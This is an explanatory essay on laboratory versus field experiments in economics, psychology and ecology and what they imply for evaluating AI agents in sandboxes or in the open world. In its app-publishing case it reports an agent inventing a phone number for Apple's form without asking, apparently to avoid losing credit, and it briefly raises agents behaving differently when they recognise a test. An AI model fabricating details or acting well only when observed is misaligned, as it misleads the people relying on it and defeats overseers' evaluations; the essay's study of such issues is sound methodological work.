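# Laboratory and field experiments: what the disputes in economics, psychology and ecology teach about studying AI agents

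## Why does it matter whether an AI agent is studied in a sandbox or in the world?

In a laboratory experiment, researchers observe their subjects in a setting built for the purpose. In a field experiment, they observe them where the subjects already live, work or trade. Economists, psychologists and ecologists have argued for decades about how far laboratory results hold outside the laboratory, and whether results from one real place hold in another. People who study AI systems now face the same choice. They can test a system in a closed environment or let it act on the internet among real customers, with real money.

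### Experiments and two kinds of validity

In an experiment, the researcher deliberately changes something and measures what follows, usually by comparison with cases left alone. Suppose a town library wants to know whether text-message reminders get books back on time. The librarian takes 400 borrowers, tosses a coin for each, and sends reminders only to those who get heads. Because of this randomisation, the two groups differ only by chance in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the library instead let borrowers sign up for reminders and compared them with the rest, those who signed up would probably be the organised ones, who would have returned their books on time anyway.

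If 80 per cent of the reminded borrowers return their books on time and 70 per cent of the others do, the estimated treatment effect is ten percentage points. A treatment effect is the difference in an outcome with and without the treatment, usually averaged over a group. The average can hide differences between borrowers, since the messages may have helped some and annoyed others. Nobody can observe the effect on a single borrower, because each borrower either got the messages that month or did not.

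Internal validity is how well a study supports a causal claim about the subjects and setting it studied. The library's study has a good deal of it, though it would have less if borrowers who got reminders also reminded their friends in the other group. External validity is how far the claim holds for other subjects, settings, treatments, outcomes or times. Assigning reminders by coin toss doesn't show whether they would work in a university library, by email, or in the third year, when people have stopped reading them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats external validity as an especially pressing problem for AI, because the systems change quickly and their users differ widely, and recommends reading any single study as evidence about one specific configuration.

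A common rule of thumb is that laboratory studies have high internal validity and low external validity, while field studies have the reverse. *StudyAlign* (2025) repeats this rule for research on human-computer interaction.

### Agents, sandboxes and the open world

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that uses tools to pursue a given goal over many steps. It might run some code, read the error message and change the code, so each action affects what it has to deal with next. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. A sandbox is a closed test environment where an agent's actions have no effect on anything outside it. A run is one complete attempt at a task.

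Most testing of agents uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, normally in a sandbox, that software can grade automatically. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for adding a different kind of study at the far end of a scale that starts with single questions and answers. They classify studies along five dimensions:

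- Openness: does the agent act among live users, services or platforms, or in a sandbox?
- Complexity and duration: would the task take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another, or only minutes or hours?
- Number of tasks: is there one task, or a handful that people can inspect closely, or a large suite?
- Human intervention: may people step in when the agent hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, or do they only set up the environment?
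- Method of evaluation: does the verdict rest mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs (the record of what it did), or on one average over many runs?

No single dimension decides whether a study counts as an open-world agent experiment. Kapoor and colleagues include a C compiler that Claude agents wrote for about $20,000, although the agents worked in a sandbox, because it was one long task that people judged by inspection. They also include Project Vend, in which an agent ran a small office shop. A narrower definition, which covers the shop but not the compiler, requires an agent to pursue a long task among real users, services or markets.

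Many of these studies are experiments only in a loose sense. They have no comparison group and no randomisation, so they cannot estimate a treatment effect, but they can still show that an agent is able to do something, which is sometimes very useful to know.

### An agent publishes an app

For their first case, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Publishing was more interesting than the coding, because a developer has to obtain signing certificates, host a privacy policy at a public address, fill in compliance forms and wait for reviewers the developer does not control. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, in a scaffold named OpenClaw. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple, and held two dry runs that stopped short of Apple's review system. This preparation took about eight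 person-hours and $50.

In the real run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, complete the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times. Four of those times had little to do with the agent's ability. Apple prevents software from clicking through sensitive dialogs such as two-factor authentication, the team had to approve the release, and the scaffold crashed once. The fifth was avoidable. The agent asked for help because it could not find login details that the team had already given it. Once prompted, it found a working key elsewhere on the machine and carried on.

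The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fictional use. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team discovered the fabrication only when they read the logs. In *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, the essay version of the same work, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues count this as the second of the run's two errors. The headline figure of one avoidable intervention leaves it out because no human stepped in.

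The bill came to about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest was spent checking whether Apple had decided, at first every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to, the agent handed these checks to subagents and shortened its daily memory files, and the running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors.

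One success is enough to show that an agent can get an app through Apple's process almost alone, and the team warned Apple four weeks before publishing. But it is poor evidence of how often an agent would succeed. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the run also did not test how the agent would handle a rejection. The agent also invented a phone number when it should have asked for one. The team had told it that it was under evaluation and would lose credit for avoidable requests for help, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that this encouraged it to invent the number. They may be right, but a single run is not enough to show it. Someone would have to randomise the instruction over many runs and count how often the agent invented a number, much as the librarian counted late books.

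### Why a benchmark score can mislead in both directions

The case against relying on benchmarks alone is that a score reflects both the ability under test and accidents of the test environment. These accidents sometimes inflate the score. If software can grade a task, developers can train models on it, and they increasingly train on tasks that resemble benchmarks. Test questions or close paraphrases also leak into training data. The grading may check too little. Kapoor and colleagues point to findings that software maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark. And a sandbox leaves out many of the difficulties of real work, such as vague instructions and unforeseen situations.

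Other accidents lower the score. An agent that could do the job may run into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out), a limit on requests or a button that fails to respond, and the benchmark records a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) traces many threats to external validity to such problems in how the model, scaffold and environment interact. If every agent on a web benchmark gets stuck at the same pop-up, the score alone won't reveal it, but a researcher who reads the logs can estimate how the agents would do without it.

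Cost also limits what benchmarks can measure. Spending $1,000 on each of several hundred tasks would be too expensive, so benchmarks keep the budget for each task small. They also report averages, but a regulator who wants early warning needs to know the best an agent can do with ample funds and a person on hand to clear incidental obstacles, because what is possible only under those conditions today may soon be cheap and common.

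Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method has drawbacks. With only one or a few runs, it cannot rank models, because results can vary more between runs of the same agent than between two agents. Another group could hardly reproduce a run exactly. The internet also accumulates worked solutions and hints, so the same task is a different test a year later, and an agent that succeeds may have looked up the answer. Logs can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so reviewers will miss things, and judging the result often takes a specialist. When humans help, it is harder to tell what the agent did itself. The team also admits that its decision not to count the scaffold's crash as anyone's failure was a judgement call.

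The app run's success was evidence about paperwork and persistence on one platform, but it was a poor guide to how agents would do at research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), a later study from the same group, agents with a similar scaffold and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, had six days to write a paper on each of two machine-learning questions. They handled the engineering, including debugging and managing the processors, but made little progress on the questions themselves, and expert reviewers rejected both papers. When the team repeated one of the questions with a different model and scaffold, many of the same failures recurred.

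### How three older fields came to the same quarrel

Social scientists have used field methods for decades, but *Reality Check* (2025) describes their adaptation to AI evaluation as relatively new. Economists came to these methods by two routes, which Nagatsu and Favereau distinguish in *Two strands of field experiments in economics* (2019). The first began in the laboratory. In the 1940s Edward Chamberlin let his students walk around a classroom and bargain freely. Later experimenters fixed the rules and paid subjects according to their choices, to control what the subjects wanted. By the late 1990s some economists worried that these controls had made the laboratory too artificial. An abstract game can confuse players, who then interpret it in their own ways, so the experimenter loses control. John List and his collaborators had already run auctions among collectors at a sports-card show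 in Denver in 1995, and economists went on to distinguish four types of experiment between the laboratory and the field. The second route began in public policy, where researchers randomly assigned people to social programmes. Their main concern was whether a programme that worked in one place would work in another, and artificiality was a minor one. Economists call both concerns "external validity", and Nagatsu and Favereau object that this confuses two problems. Their objection also applies to studies of AI agents, because moving a test from a sandbox to the App Store makes it less artificial but doesn't show whether the results would hold on other platforms.

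In psychology, the difficulty arose because subjects knew they were being studied. Martin Orne found that participants can pick up cues about the result an experimenter expects and then produce it. He called these cues demand characteristics. The laboratory setting itself might therefore cause an effect observed there. Psychologists have since faced a more basic problem, which is that many published results do not recur even when other researchers repeat the study. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites the best-known count, from 2015, in which 97 per cent of the original studies reported statistically significant results, compared with 36 per cent of the replications.

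In ecology the dispute is largely about the size of experiments. An ecologist can fill fifty bottles with lake water, add fertiliser to half of them and have a clean comparison within days or weeks, but the bottles leave out the lake's fish, mud and winters. Fertilising a whole lake includes all of these, but the ecologist seldom has a nearly identical lake to leave unfertilised for comparison, and may wait years for the result.

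### Models can be copied, and the world cannot

The analogy with people and lakes is limited because an experimenter can copy a model exactly. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, build a standard of evidence on this fact. A psychiatrist judging whether an event changed a patient has to use a population norm or the patient's own past, but a researcher studying a model can take an identical copy that never went through the event and run both under the same conditions. This comes close to observing one subject both with and without the event, which the librarian could never do with a borrower and the reminders.

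Resetting is also easy, within limits. Starting a new conversation removes any changes caused by the text of the old one, but not what training put into the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Many agents also keep notes in files, which an experimenter must delete to get a fresh start. Even then, identical copies given identical input may act differently, because a model picks each word partly at random. Schulz and Scheuber therefore compare repeated runs, never single replies. A thousand runs of one model are still a narrower sample than a thousand people, because every run studies the same model.

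Recruiting and paying human participants takes time and money, which discourages researchers from trying every possible version of a study. Vaccaro points out that running another version on a model takes seconds and costs pennies, so a researcher may be tempted to keep adjusting the wording or settings until the hoped-for result appears. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The versions differed in the model, the instructions, the treatment of outliers and other choices, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Replication can also fail when a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company may change the model's behaviour while keeping its name.

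In the open world most of the advantage disappears, because only the agent can be reset. The team could restart the app-building agent tomorrow from the same state, but it could not restore Apple's review queue or the internet to their state during the first run. Repetition also becomes slow and expensive. At roughly $1,000 and ten days each, a hundred runs would cost about $100,000 and take nearly three years if done one after another. Apple's reviewers would also presumably start to notice that they were receiving so many breathing-exercise apps.

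## What kinds of experiment lie between the laboratory and the field?

A study of AI agents can fall between a sandbox test and a test on the App Store. Economists often change one feature of a laboratory experiment at a time, for instance by replacing the students with professional traders. Harrison and List (2004), in *Field Experiments*, sorted these designs into types that economists still use. They classified studies by six features. Al-Ubaydli and List (2012), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, give these as the subjects, the information the subjects bring, the goods, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the surroundings.

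### The four types

A conventional laboratory experiment gives an artificial task to people who are easy to recruit, usually students. In the dictator game, for example, one player decides how much of a sum to pass to another player, who has no say. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) reports that 60 to 80 per cent of players normally pass something, and that the average gift is about 20 per cent of the sum. When Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had players earn the money first and gave them full anonymity, more than 95 per cent kept all of it.

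An artefactual field experiment keeps the artificial task but recruits subjects from the population the researcher wants to study. Joseph Henrich and colleagues had people in fifteen small-scale communities play the dictator game and similar games under almost identical rules. *Field Experiments in Economics* (Levitt and List, 2008) reports that behaviour varied enormously between communities, in ways that reflected everyday life. The Orma, for example, gave generously in a game they thought resembled harambee, their custom of collecting money from households for a road or a school. The name "artefactual" is a compromise, because Harrison and List could not agree on whether such studies are field experiments.

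In a framed field experiment, the goods, tasks or stakes are also real, but the subjects know about the study. List and Lucking-Reiley auctioned sports cards at a trading show, with two bidders and two cards in each auction. Under the first rule, both cards sold at the third-highest of the four bids, so a low bid for a second card could make the first one cheaper. Under the second rule, winners paid the bids that theirs had displaced, which removed the incentive to bid low. As theory predicted, people bid less for the second card under the first rule. They also bid more for the first card, which theory did not predict but later laboratory experiments also found.

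The subjects of a natural field experiment go about their ordinary business without knowing they are being studied. Hossain and Morgan sold matched pairs of CDs and Xbox games on eBay, and varied the shipping charge and the lowest total price they would accept. A higher minimum attracted fewer bidders and made a sale less likely, but raised the expected revenue from the items that sold. Hossain and Morgan suggest that bidders tend to ignore shipping costs unless they are unusually large.

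Some studies are hard to classify. In 1972 Peter Bohm asked a random sample of Stockholm residents what they would pay for a preview of a television show. Levitt and List call this an artefactual experiment, but in another paper List and his co-author Al-Ubaydli call it a framed one. Stating which features a study changed is therefore safer than relying on its label.

### List's model

In his 2026 paper, List distinguishes the four types with three variables, each set to 0 or 1. S is 1 if the subjects come from the target population, E is 1 if the environment is natural, and A is 1 if the subjects know about the study. A laboratory experiment has S = 0, E = 0 and A = 1. Setting S to 1 gives the artefactual type, also setting E to 1 gives the framed type, and then setting A to 0 gives the natural type.

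The model then assumes that people choose whatever gives them the most utility:

U = (1 − ψ) × π + ψ × M

Here π is the payoff in money or other market terms, and M is the moral or social payoff, including how one appears to others. The weight on M is ψ, which lies between 0 and 1. List assumes that ψ is larger when people know about the study.

A hypothetical card dealer can save $4 by handing over a worn card instead of a good one, and values honesty at 6 on the same scale. If ψ, the weight on honesty, is 0.1, cheating brings 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and honesty 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so the dealer cheats. If an observer raises ψ to 0.5, the dealer's preferences stay the same, but cheating now brings 2 and honesty 3, so the dealer hands over the good card.

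People who know about a study can also decline to join it. In List's model a person takes part only if

p × (expected utility if treated) + (1 − p) × (utility if untreated) − cost of taking part + fee ≥ utility of doing something else

where p is the chance of receiving the treatment. People who expect to gain from the treatment are therefore more likely to volunteer, and so are people with little else to do. A higher fee or a higher p brings in some of those who expect to gain less. Al-Ubaydli and List give the example of Head Start, a preschool programme. If the parents who enrol are those who think it will help their child, and they are right, a randomised trial among them gives a correct estimate for volunteers and too high a figure for everyone else. A natural field experiment avoids this filter because nobody is invited to join a study.

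### Dividing up the gap

List uses the switches to explain why a laboratory estimate may differ from the effect in the market. His reference effect is the average effect on the target population, in its natural environment, with no awareness of a study and no filter for volunteers. The gap is then a sum:

laboratory effect − reference effect = population part + environment part + scrutiny part + participation part

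For an invented example, suppose a charity wants to know how far an offer to match donations raises the share of people who give. Researchers run all four types of experiment and get these results, in percentage points:

| Type | Subjects and task | Know about the study? | Invented estimate | Drop from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Students, donation game | Yes | 20 | |
| Artefactual | Past donors, donation game | Yes | 16 | 4 (population) |
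| Framed | Past donors, real appeal | Yes | 11 | 5 (environment) |
| Natural | Past donors, real appeal | No | 5 | 6 (scrutiny and participation) |

Of the 15-point total gap, the last 6 points cannot be divided between scrutiny and participation, because moving from a framed to a natural experiment removes both awareness of being studied and the volunteer filter. To separate the two effects, the charity could ask donors whether they would join a study, wait some months, and then send all of them an ordinary appeal with the matching offer randomised. If the offer raised giving by 8 points among those who had said yes, scrutiny would account for 3 points (11 − 8) and participation for the other 3 (8 − 5).

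The figures for population and environment also depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the researchers had changed the environment first, by sending the real appeal to students who knew about the study. If the effect had been 15 points, environment would still account for 5 points and population for 4. But if it had been 19, environment would account for 1 point and population for 8. In that case the two factors interact, because moving from the game to the real appeal hardly changes the students' response but changes the donors' a good deal. List's sum has no term for such interactions. A researcher who ran all four types of experiment still wouldn't know which split was right, because none of them tests students in the natural environment.

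Sampling error adds to the difficulty. If each estimate came from a separate sample and had a standard error of 2 points, the difference between two estimates would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the 4-point difference attributed to population could well be chance.

### Where studies of AI agents fit

List's model is about people, so applying it to AI agents is an inference. The population switch corresponds to the AI model and its scaffold, and is on when someone would deploy that combination. The environment switch covers the tools, the data and the parties the agent deals with, such as customers and suppliers. Awareness depends on signs of a test, such as an inbox in which every message arrived in the same minute.

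A benchmark usually belongs with the laboratory experiments, because its tasks are artificial and its scaffold may be one that no business uses. A sandboxed business simulation is closer to the artefactual type if it runs the model and scaffold a real shop would use. Realistic invoices don't make it a framed experiment, because the customers and money are still simulated. An announced deployment is near the framed type, because it has real customers and an agent that knows about the evaluation. The app-building run from Kapoor and colleagues belongs here because its agent knew about the evaluation. An unannounced deployment comes closest to the natural type if it includes a randomised comparison and neither the agent nor its customers have any sign of a study.

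The analogy between human subjects and AI models is limited in several ways. Researchers can keep people unaware of a study by saying nothing, but a model may detect a test from implausible data, or treat a real task as a test. It may also behave differently in tests for reasons unrelated to its image, such as training on similar tests, so List's ψ may not explain the difference.

Deployers choose whether their models take part in a study, and a company that expects its agent to do well has more reason to let researchers in. An unannounced deployment can therefore have a participation problem, which List's equation rules out for natural field experiments. List accepts that a partner firm's customers may be a convenience sample, but he treats this as a separate problem of generalising to other settings. For agents, selection by deployers seems too important to leave out of the equation.

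Experimenters need to treat whether the people who deal with the agent are aware of the study as a separate variable from whether the agent is. Office workers who know that the new AI shopkeeper is an experiment may make absurd requests for fun. They are not behaving as ordinary customers would, even if the agent does not detect that it is in a study.

### Consent of the people who meet the agent

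People who buy from an agent, review its app or answer its emails are subjects too, and unlike the model, they could refuse to take part if asked. The Belmont Report, the founding document of modern US research ethics, allows researchers to withhold information from subjects if the study truly requires it, the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and there is a plan to inform subjects afterwards where appropriate. The Common Rule, the US regulation that puts these principles into practice, lets an ethics board waive consent on similar terms, provided the waiver does not harm subjects' rights or welfare. List, who defends covert experiments on people, reports that boards have approved hundreds of natural field experiments with such waivers over three decades.

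He also points out that governments and firms routinely impose untested policies and prices on millions of people without asking them. This shows a double standard, but not that the untested policies were acceptable.

According to List, natural field experiments automatically meet the minimal-risk condition, because subjects face no more risk than they would have anyway. That is plausible when a company's agent already answers customers and researchers randomise between two harmless ways of wording its replies. It is much less plausible when researchers have just released an agent into a market. For example, Apple's reviewers would not have received a form with an invented phone number without the study. In such cases, researchers would need to show that the risks are minimal, and precautions such as having a person approve every message would make the environment less natural.

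Researchers cannot easily ask permission beforehand if the agent may contact people unexpectedly. They at least need a record of everyone it dealt with so that they can inform those people later. They can also tell people that the agent is software without telling them about the study. If the agent would identify itself in ordinary use, this disclosure is part of the natural environment and does not compromise the study.

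List himself considers open designs "ethically dominant" where awareness and selection do not distort the result. For example, in a test of whether an agent keeps its accounts correctly, researchers can probably tell the agent's customers everything about the experiment.

### Is the natural field experiment the right reference?

List wrote his 2026 paper to defend laboratory experiments, whose share of papers in the *American Economic Review* has more than halved since 2000. Researchers can randomise in all four types, but a sound causal estimate also requires that one subject's treatment does not affect another subject, that everyone receives the treatment assigned to them, and that researchers can observe the outcomes. Researchers can enforce these conditions in a laboratory, but in a market, customers compare prices, workers swap shifts and some people drop out of the data. A sandbox has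 similar advantages for studying AI agents, since researchers can isolate each run and log every action.

Experimenters cannot fully control who volunteers for a laboratory study or how subjects interpret an artificial task. Professional bidders, for example, avoid overpaying in their usual kind of auction but overpay in an unfamiliar laboratory version. List therefore thinks that a research programme needs both laboratory and field evidence. In his study of discrimination in a real marketplace, which Levitt and List describe, a natural field experiment showed that minority buyers received worse offers, but not why. Artefactual and framed experiments then suggested that the cause was not dislike or differences in bargaining skill but statistical discrimination, in which sellers use a buyer's group to guess how that buyer will bargain.

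One objection to List's equations is that they favour the natural field experiment from the start. He defines the reference effect as the effect that a natural field experiment estimates, so that design's gap is zero by definition. List acknowledges this and calls the advantage structural, not empirical. But other reference effects are possible. *Experiments, Policy, and Theory in Development Economics*, a reply to Glenn Harrison's complaint about intolerance towards laboratory work, argues that laboratory experiments and randomised trials serve different scientific objectives. *Generalizing from Lab Experiments* (2024) describes the economist Colin Camerer's related distinction between a scientific view and a policy view. On the scientific view, all empirical studies add evidence about how economic factors influence behaviour, whereas the policy view stresses generalisability. Someone who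 takes the scientific view has little reason to judge every design by how far it departs from one market.

Even on the policy view, the reference may be the wrong market. List's example is a retailer whose experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026 gives the right answer for those customers, while a policymaker needs the answer for Phoenix in 2030. In the invented charity example, if the next appeal went to a country where the true effect was 14 points, the artefactual estimate of 16 would be closer than the natural estimate of 5. It would be closer only by luck, since nobody could have known the true effect beforehand. Still, the example shows that an estimate with no gap in one market can be badly wrong in another.

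List's arithmetic is still correct, but the objection means that researchers should choose the reference to suit the decision. If a company will monitor its agent in ordinary use and tell it so, the company needs to know the effect when the agent is aware of being observed. A regulator who worries that an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test needs to know the effect when the agent is unaware.

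## How often do laboratory results hold in the field?

The charity's figures were invented, but economists have measured real gaps between the laboratory and the field. They still disagree about how large these gaps usually are and which ones matter. Much of the argument goes back to *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?* In that paper, Levitt and List (2007) listed five things besides money that influence behaviour in a laboratory: moral considerations, scrutiny, the context of the decision, who chooses to take part, and the size of the stakes. These often differ outside the laboratory, so they advised great caution in applying laboratory results there. They were mainly concerned with games that measure social preferences, such as a willingness to give up money for fairness or someone else's welfare.

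### The sports-card dealers

Their main example was an experiment List published in 2006. It used a gift exchange game, in which a buyer offers a price and the seller then chooses the quality of the goods. Better quality costs the seller more and the rules do not require it, so a purely selfish seller would supply the worst quality at any price. In laboratories, sellers usually reward higher offers with better goods, and many economists took this as evidence of social preferences.

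List first ran the standard game with experienced sports-card dealers and got the usual result. He then had them sell real baseball cards in the laboratory. The value of these cards depends on small flaws that untrained buyers can hardly see, so professional graders rated them afterward. Dealers had again given better cards to buyers who offered more. Finally, he sent buyers to the floor of a card show to make similar offers to dealers who did not know about the experiment. These dealers supplied high quality only when their reputation was at risk, and price and quality had little statistical relationship when they believed that a buyer could not have the card graded or when they expected little further business.

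This is a closer comparison than most, because List drew dealers from the same group and used the same kind of goods in the last two stages. But the dealers who had declined his invitation to the laboratory seemed less generous on the show floor than those who had accepted. Part of the gap may therefore reflect who volunteered, although the estimates were imprecise.

### Camerer's reanalysis and his count

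Colin Camerer asked List for the data and reanalysed them. He concentrated on out-of-town dealers, whom he considered the closest match between the two settings. He tested whether the quality they supplied responded more strongly to price in the laboratory than at the show, and found no statistically reliable difference.

Al-Ubaydli and List reply that Camerer discarded hundreds of observations. The field data cover six conditions, because local and out-of-town dealers each sold cards before a grading service was announced, after the announcement, and once the service was running. Reputation should matter more to local dealers, and more as grading approaches. Before the announcement, neither group gave better cards for higher offers. Dealers also supplied worse cards at the show than in the laboratory for the same prices, and Camerer agrees that they did.

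Their objection to two of Camerer's statistical tests is weak. They point out that he and the leading journals seldom use these tests, but this does not show that the tests are wrong for these data, and they chose not to run the simulations that might have settled the matter. Their complaint about the discarded data is more convincing, because a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. Suppose that each extra dollar raised quality by 0.6 grades in the laboratory and 0.1 at the show, each with a standard error of 0.25. The difference of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.35, so it would not be statistically significant, even though the laboratory response was six times as large. Such a result would not show that dealers behave the same way in both places.

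Camerer also counted other studies. According to *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*, a student's term paper on the dispute, he found six closely matched comparisons of laboratory and field, only one of which gave clear evidence of a difference. Of the looser comparisons, more than 20 showed good agreement and two showed very different results. He concluded that there was "no replicated evidence" that laboratory data in economics fail to carry over to the central features of field data.

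However, Camerer did not use the same standard of agreement throughout. Coppock and Green (2015) point out in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* that he counted one pair of studies as agreeing because the effects had the same sign, another because the estimates were similar, and another because of modest correlations in how generously people behaved. According to the term paper, he also dismissed a difference in cheating between laboratory and field because the original paper did not report whether it was significant. The student obtained the data and found that the difference was significant. A student's regression is not strong evidence, but it shows how much the count depends on judgement.

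Stoop and colleagues, whose study Al-Ubaydli and List describe, looked for the cause of a gap between laboratory and field results among recreational fishermen. In laboratories, people reliably contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, but the fishermen hardly cooperated at all when the researchers built a similar dilemma into their fishing. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and ruled out both the type of subject and the laboratory setting as causes. The same game produced much the same result in both places. Behaviour changed sharply when they changed the task, although in theory this should have made no difference. A gap between laboratory and field results may therefore have little to do with the laboratory setting.

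### Direction and size

Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, argue that much of this debate is about the wrong question. Most experimenters want to know whether a change raises or lowers an outcome, and few of them expect the exact size of the effect to recur elsewhere. They illustrate the difference with a framework from the economists Falk and Heckman, who write an outcome Y as a function of everything that causes it:

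Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ)

The experiment changes X₁, and the other Xs are the other causes of Y, such as the subjects' experience or the stakes. The size of the effect carries over to the field if it does not depend on the other causes and each extra unit of X₁ adds the same amount to Y. For the direction to carry over, it is enough that increasing X₁ always moves Y in the same direction, whatever the values of the other causes.

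Suppose that Y = X₁ × X₂, where Y is extra sales, X₁ is a discount in dollars and X₂ is how closely shoppers read the price tags. If X₂ is 5 in the laboratory but 1 in a real shop, each dollar of discount adds five sales in the laboratory and only one in the shop. The laboratory result has the right direction but is five times too large. The direction would change only if X₂ became negative, perhaps because shoppers took a discount as a sign of poor quality.

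The two sides disagree less about the direction of effects than their exchanges suggest. Al-Ubaydli and List say that laboratories are well suited to finding the direction of an effect but badly suited to giving precise estimates. Falk and Heckman conclude that an experiment can be informative by itself if it mirrors the question and population of interest, and that otherwise researchers need a model to apply its result elsewhere. Kessler and Vesterlund think that few experiments could meet either condition, but that researchers can often predict the direction of an effect anyway.

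An effect found in the laboratory sometimes reverses in the field. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays what they bid, including the losers. Theory predicted that this would raise more money for charity than other methods, and two laboratory studies found that it did, but in two field studies it raised less. The laboratory studies assumed that everyone would bid, but many potential donors in the field did not take part.

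The second case is the Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Dutch auctions raised less money than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory, but more in a field study. Katok and Kwasnica traced the difference to how fast the price fell. It dropped by 0.75 to 2 per cent of its maximum every second in the original laboratory studies, and by about 5 per cent a day in the field study. When they varied the speed in a laboratory, Dutch auctions raised less than sealed-bid auctions if the price fell quickly and more if it fell slowly.

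Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that these failures came from leaving out an important feature of the decision, rather than from anything inherent in laboratory work, such as scrutiny. They know of no evidence that the differences that Camerer and his opponents dispute reverse an effect. This distinction helps researchers designing the next experiment, who can correct the omission, for example by slowing down a clock, but it helps less if a charity has already held the wrong type of auction. In psychology, Mitchell's comparison of laboratory and field effects (2012) also found sign reversals, and the match between the two varied by subfield.

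A general principle can also hold in two settings but have opposite effects. Statistical discrimination led List's sports-card dealers to quote women higher prices, but in a study of taxi fares in Lima it disadvantaged men, who were willing to pay more than women.

Many decisions depend on the size of an effect as well as its direction. If a reminder scheme costs the library $2 per borrower and each extra book returned on time is worth $40, the scheme must raise on-time returns by at least five percentage points to pay for itself. The librarian cannot decide whether to buy it from a laboratory study that shows only that reminders help.

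### Experiments that were never meant to generalise

In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook argued that many experiments test theories and were never meant to generalise. If a theory predicts that people will do something under certain conditions, a researcher can create those conditions, however odd, and see whether they do it. Levitt and List concede in a footnote that generalising may matter little in such a test, and that an experimenter may want an artificial setting because it makes the test cleaner. Camerer's scientific view is that experiments are for finding general principles, and that whether their results carry over to the field is irrelevant and often a distraction.

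Kessler and Vesterlund disagree with Camerer on this point. They argue that a principle is general only if it holds in other settings with similar features. They see no reason to run an experiment if the experimenter expects the direction of the result to change outside the laboratory.

They also think that a negative result in the laboratory is more informative than a positive one, because a theory that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to work in a messier world, while one that passes still needs further tests. They borrow the economist Arthur Schram's comparison to aircraft, which make trial flights before carrying passengers even if they flew well in a wind tunnel. But negative results can also mislead. A researcher who saw the professional bidders only in their unfamiliar laboratory auction would have wrongly rejected the theory that they bid sensibly at work.

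### What the systematic comparisons found

A count of agreements and disagreements depends heavily on which studies the author picks. Coppock and Green tried to reduce this problem by setting rules for which studies to include and putting the results into a common format. Twelve studies met their criteria, including only two of Camerer's six close comparisons. Across the 12, the Spearman correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73. This measure is 1 if the treatments, ranked by effect, have the same order in both settings, and 0 if the two orders have no tendency to match.

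Coppock and Green call the correspondence between laboratory and field results quite strong, and it did not depend on any one study. But they warn that researchers choose which comparisons to make and which results to publish. The two sides of each comparison also differ in many ways. One study of bribery compared Canadian university students with temporary workers in Burkina Faso. If the results of such a comparison differ, it is hard to tell whether the people or the setting caused the difference. If the results agree, the effects of the people and the setting may have cancelled each other out.

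Herbst and Mas asked the narrower question of how much more productive workers become when their colleagues do. They compared estimates from 11 experimental studies and 23 observational studies of real workplaces. Pacific Standard's *Do Economics Experiments Have Anything to Do With Reality?* reports that when co-workers became 1 per cent more productive, a worker's own productivity rose by an average of about 0.15 per cent in the experiments and 0.11 per cent in the workplaces. Most experimental estimates lay between 0.04 and 0.24 per cent, and most workplace estimates between 0.06 and 0.15 per cent.

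Herbst and Mas were surprised that the sizes agreed, because even defenders of laboratory experiments had often claimed only that the direction of an effect would carry over. The agreement is good evidence about this one effect, although the experimental average is still about a third higher than the workplace average. It is much weaker evidence about gift exchange or charity, where moral considerations and the presence of an observer probably matter more. The workplace studies were also observational, so they may contain errors of their own.

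### Why a high correlation can hide large errors

A correlation of 0.73, or even a perfect one, says nothing about whether the effects have the same size. Here are four invented treatments, with their effects in percentage points in one laboratory and two possible fields:

| Treatment | Laboratory | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reminder | 2 | 0.4 | −3 |
| Personal letter | 4 | 0.8 | −1 |
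| Phone call | 6 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Home visit | 10 | 2.0 | 5 |

In Field A every effect is a fifth of the laboratory effect. In Field B every effect is five points lower than in the laboratory, and two have changed sign. The correlation with the laboratory is 1 in both fields, because the order of the treatments and their relative spacing have not changed. A charity choosing the best of the four treatments could rely on the laboratory results and would pick home visits. But if it used those results to set a budget, it would overestimate the benefit fivefold in Field A, and sending the reminders in Field B would do harm.

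Correlations between laboratory and field results also depend on how varied the treatments are. A home visit is easy to rank above a short reminder, and a set of treatments that differ this much gives a high correlation. If all the treatments were slightly different versions of the same letter, random error could change their order even if the laboratory estimates were basically sound.

### False alarms and real differences

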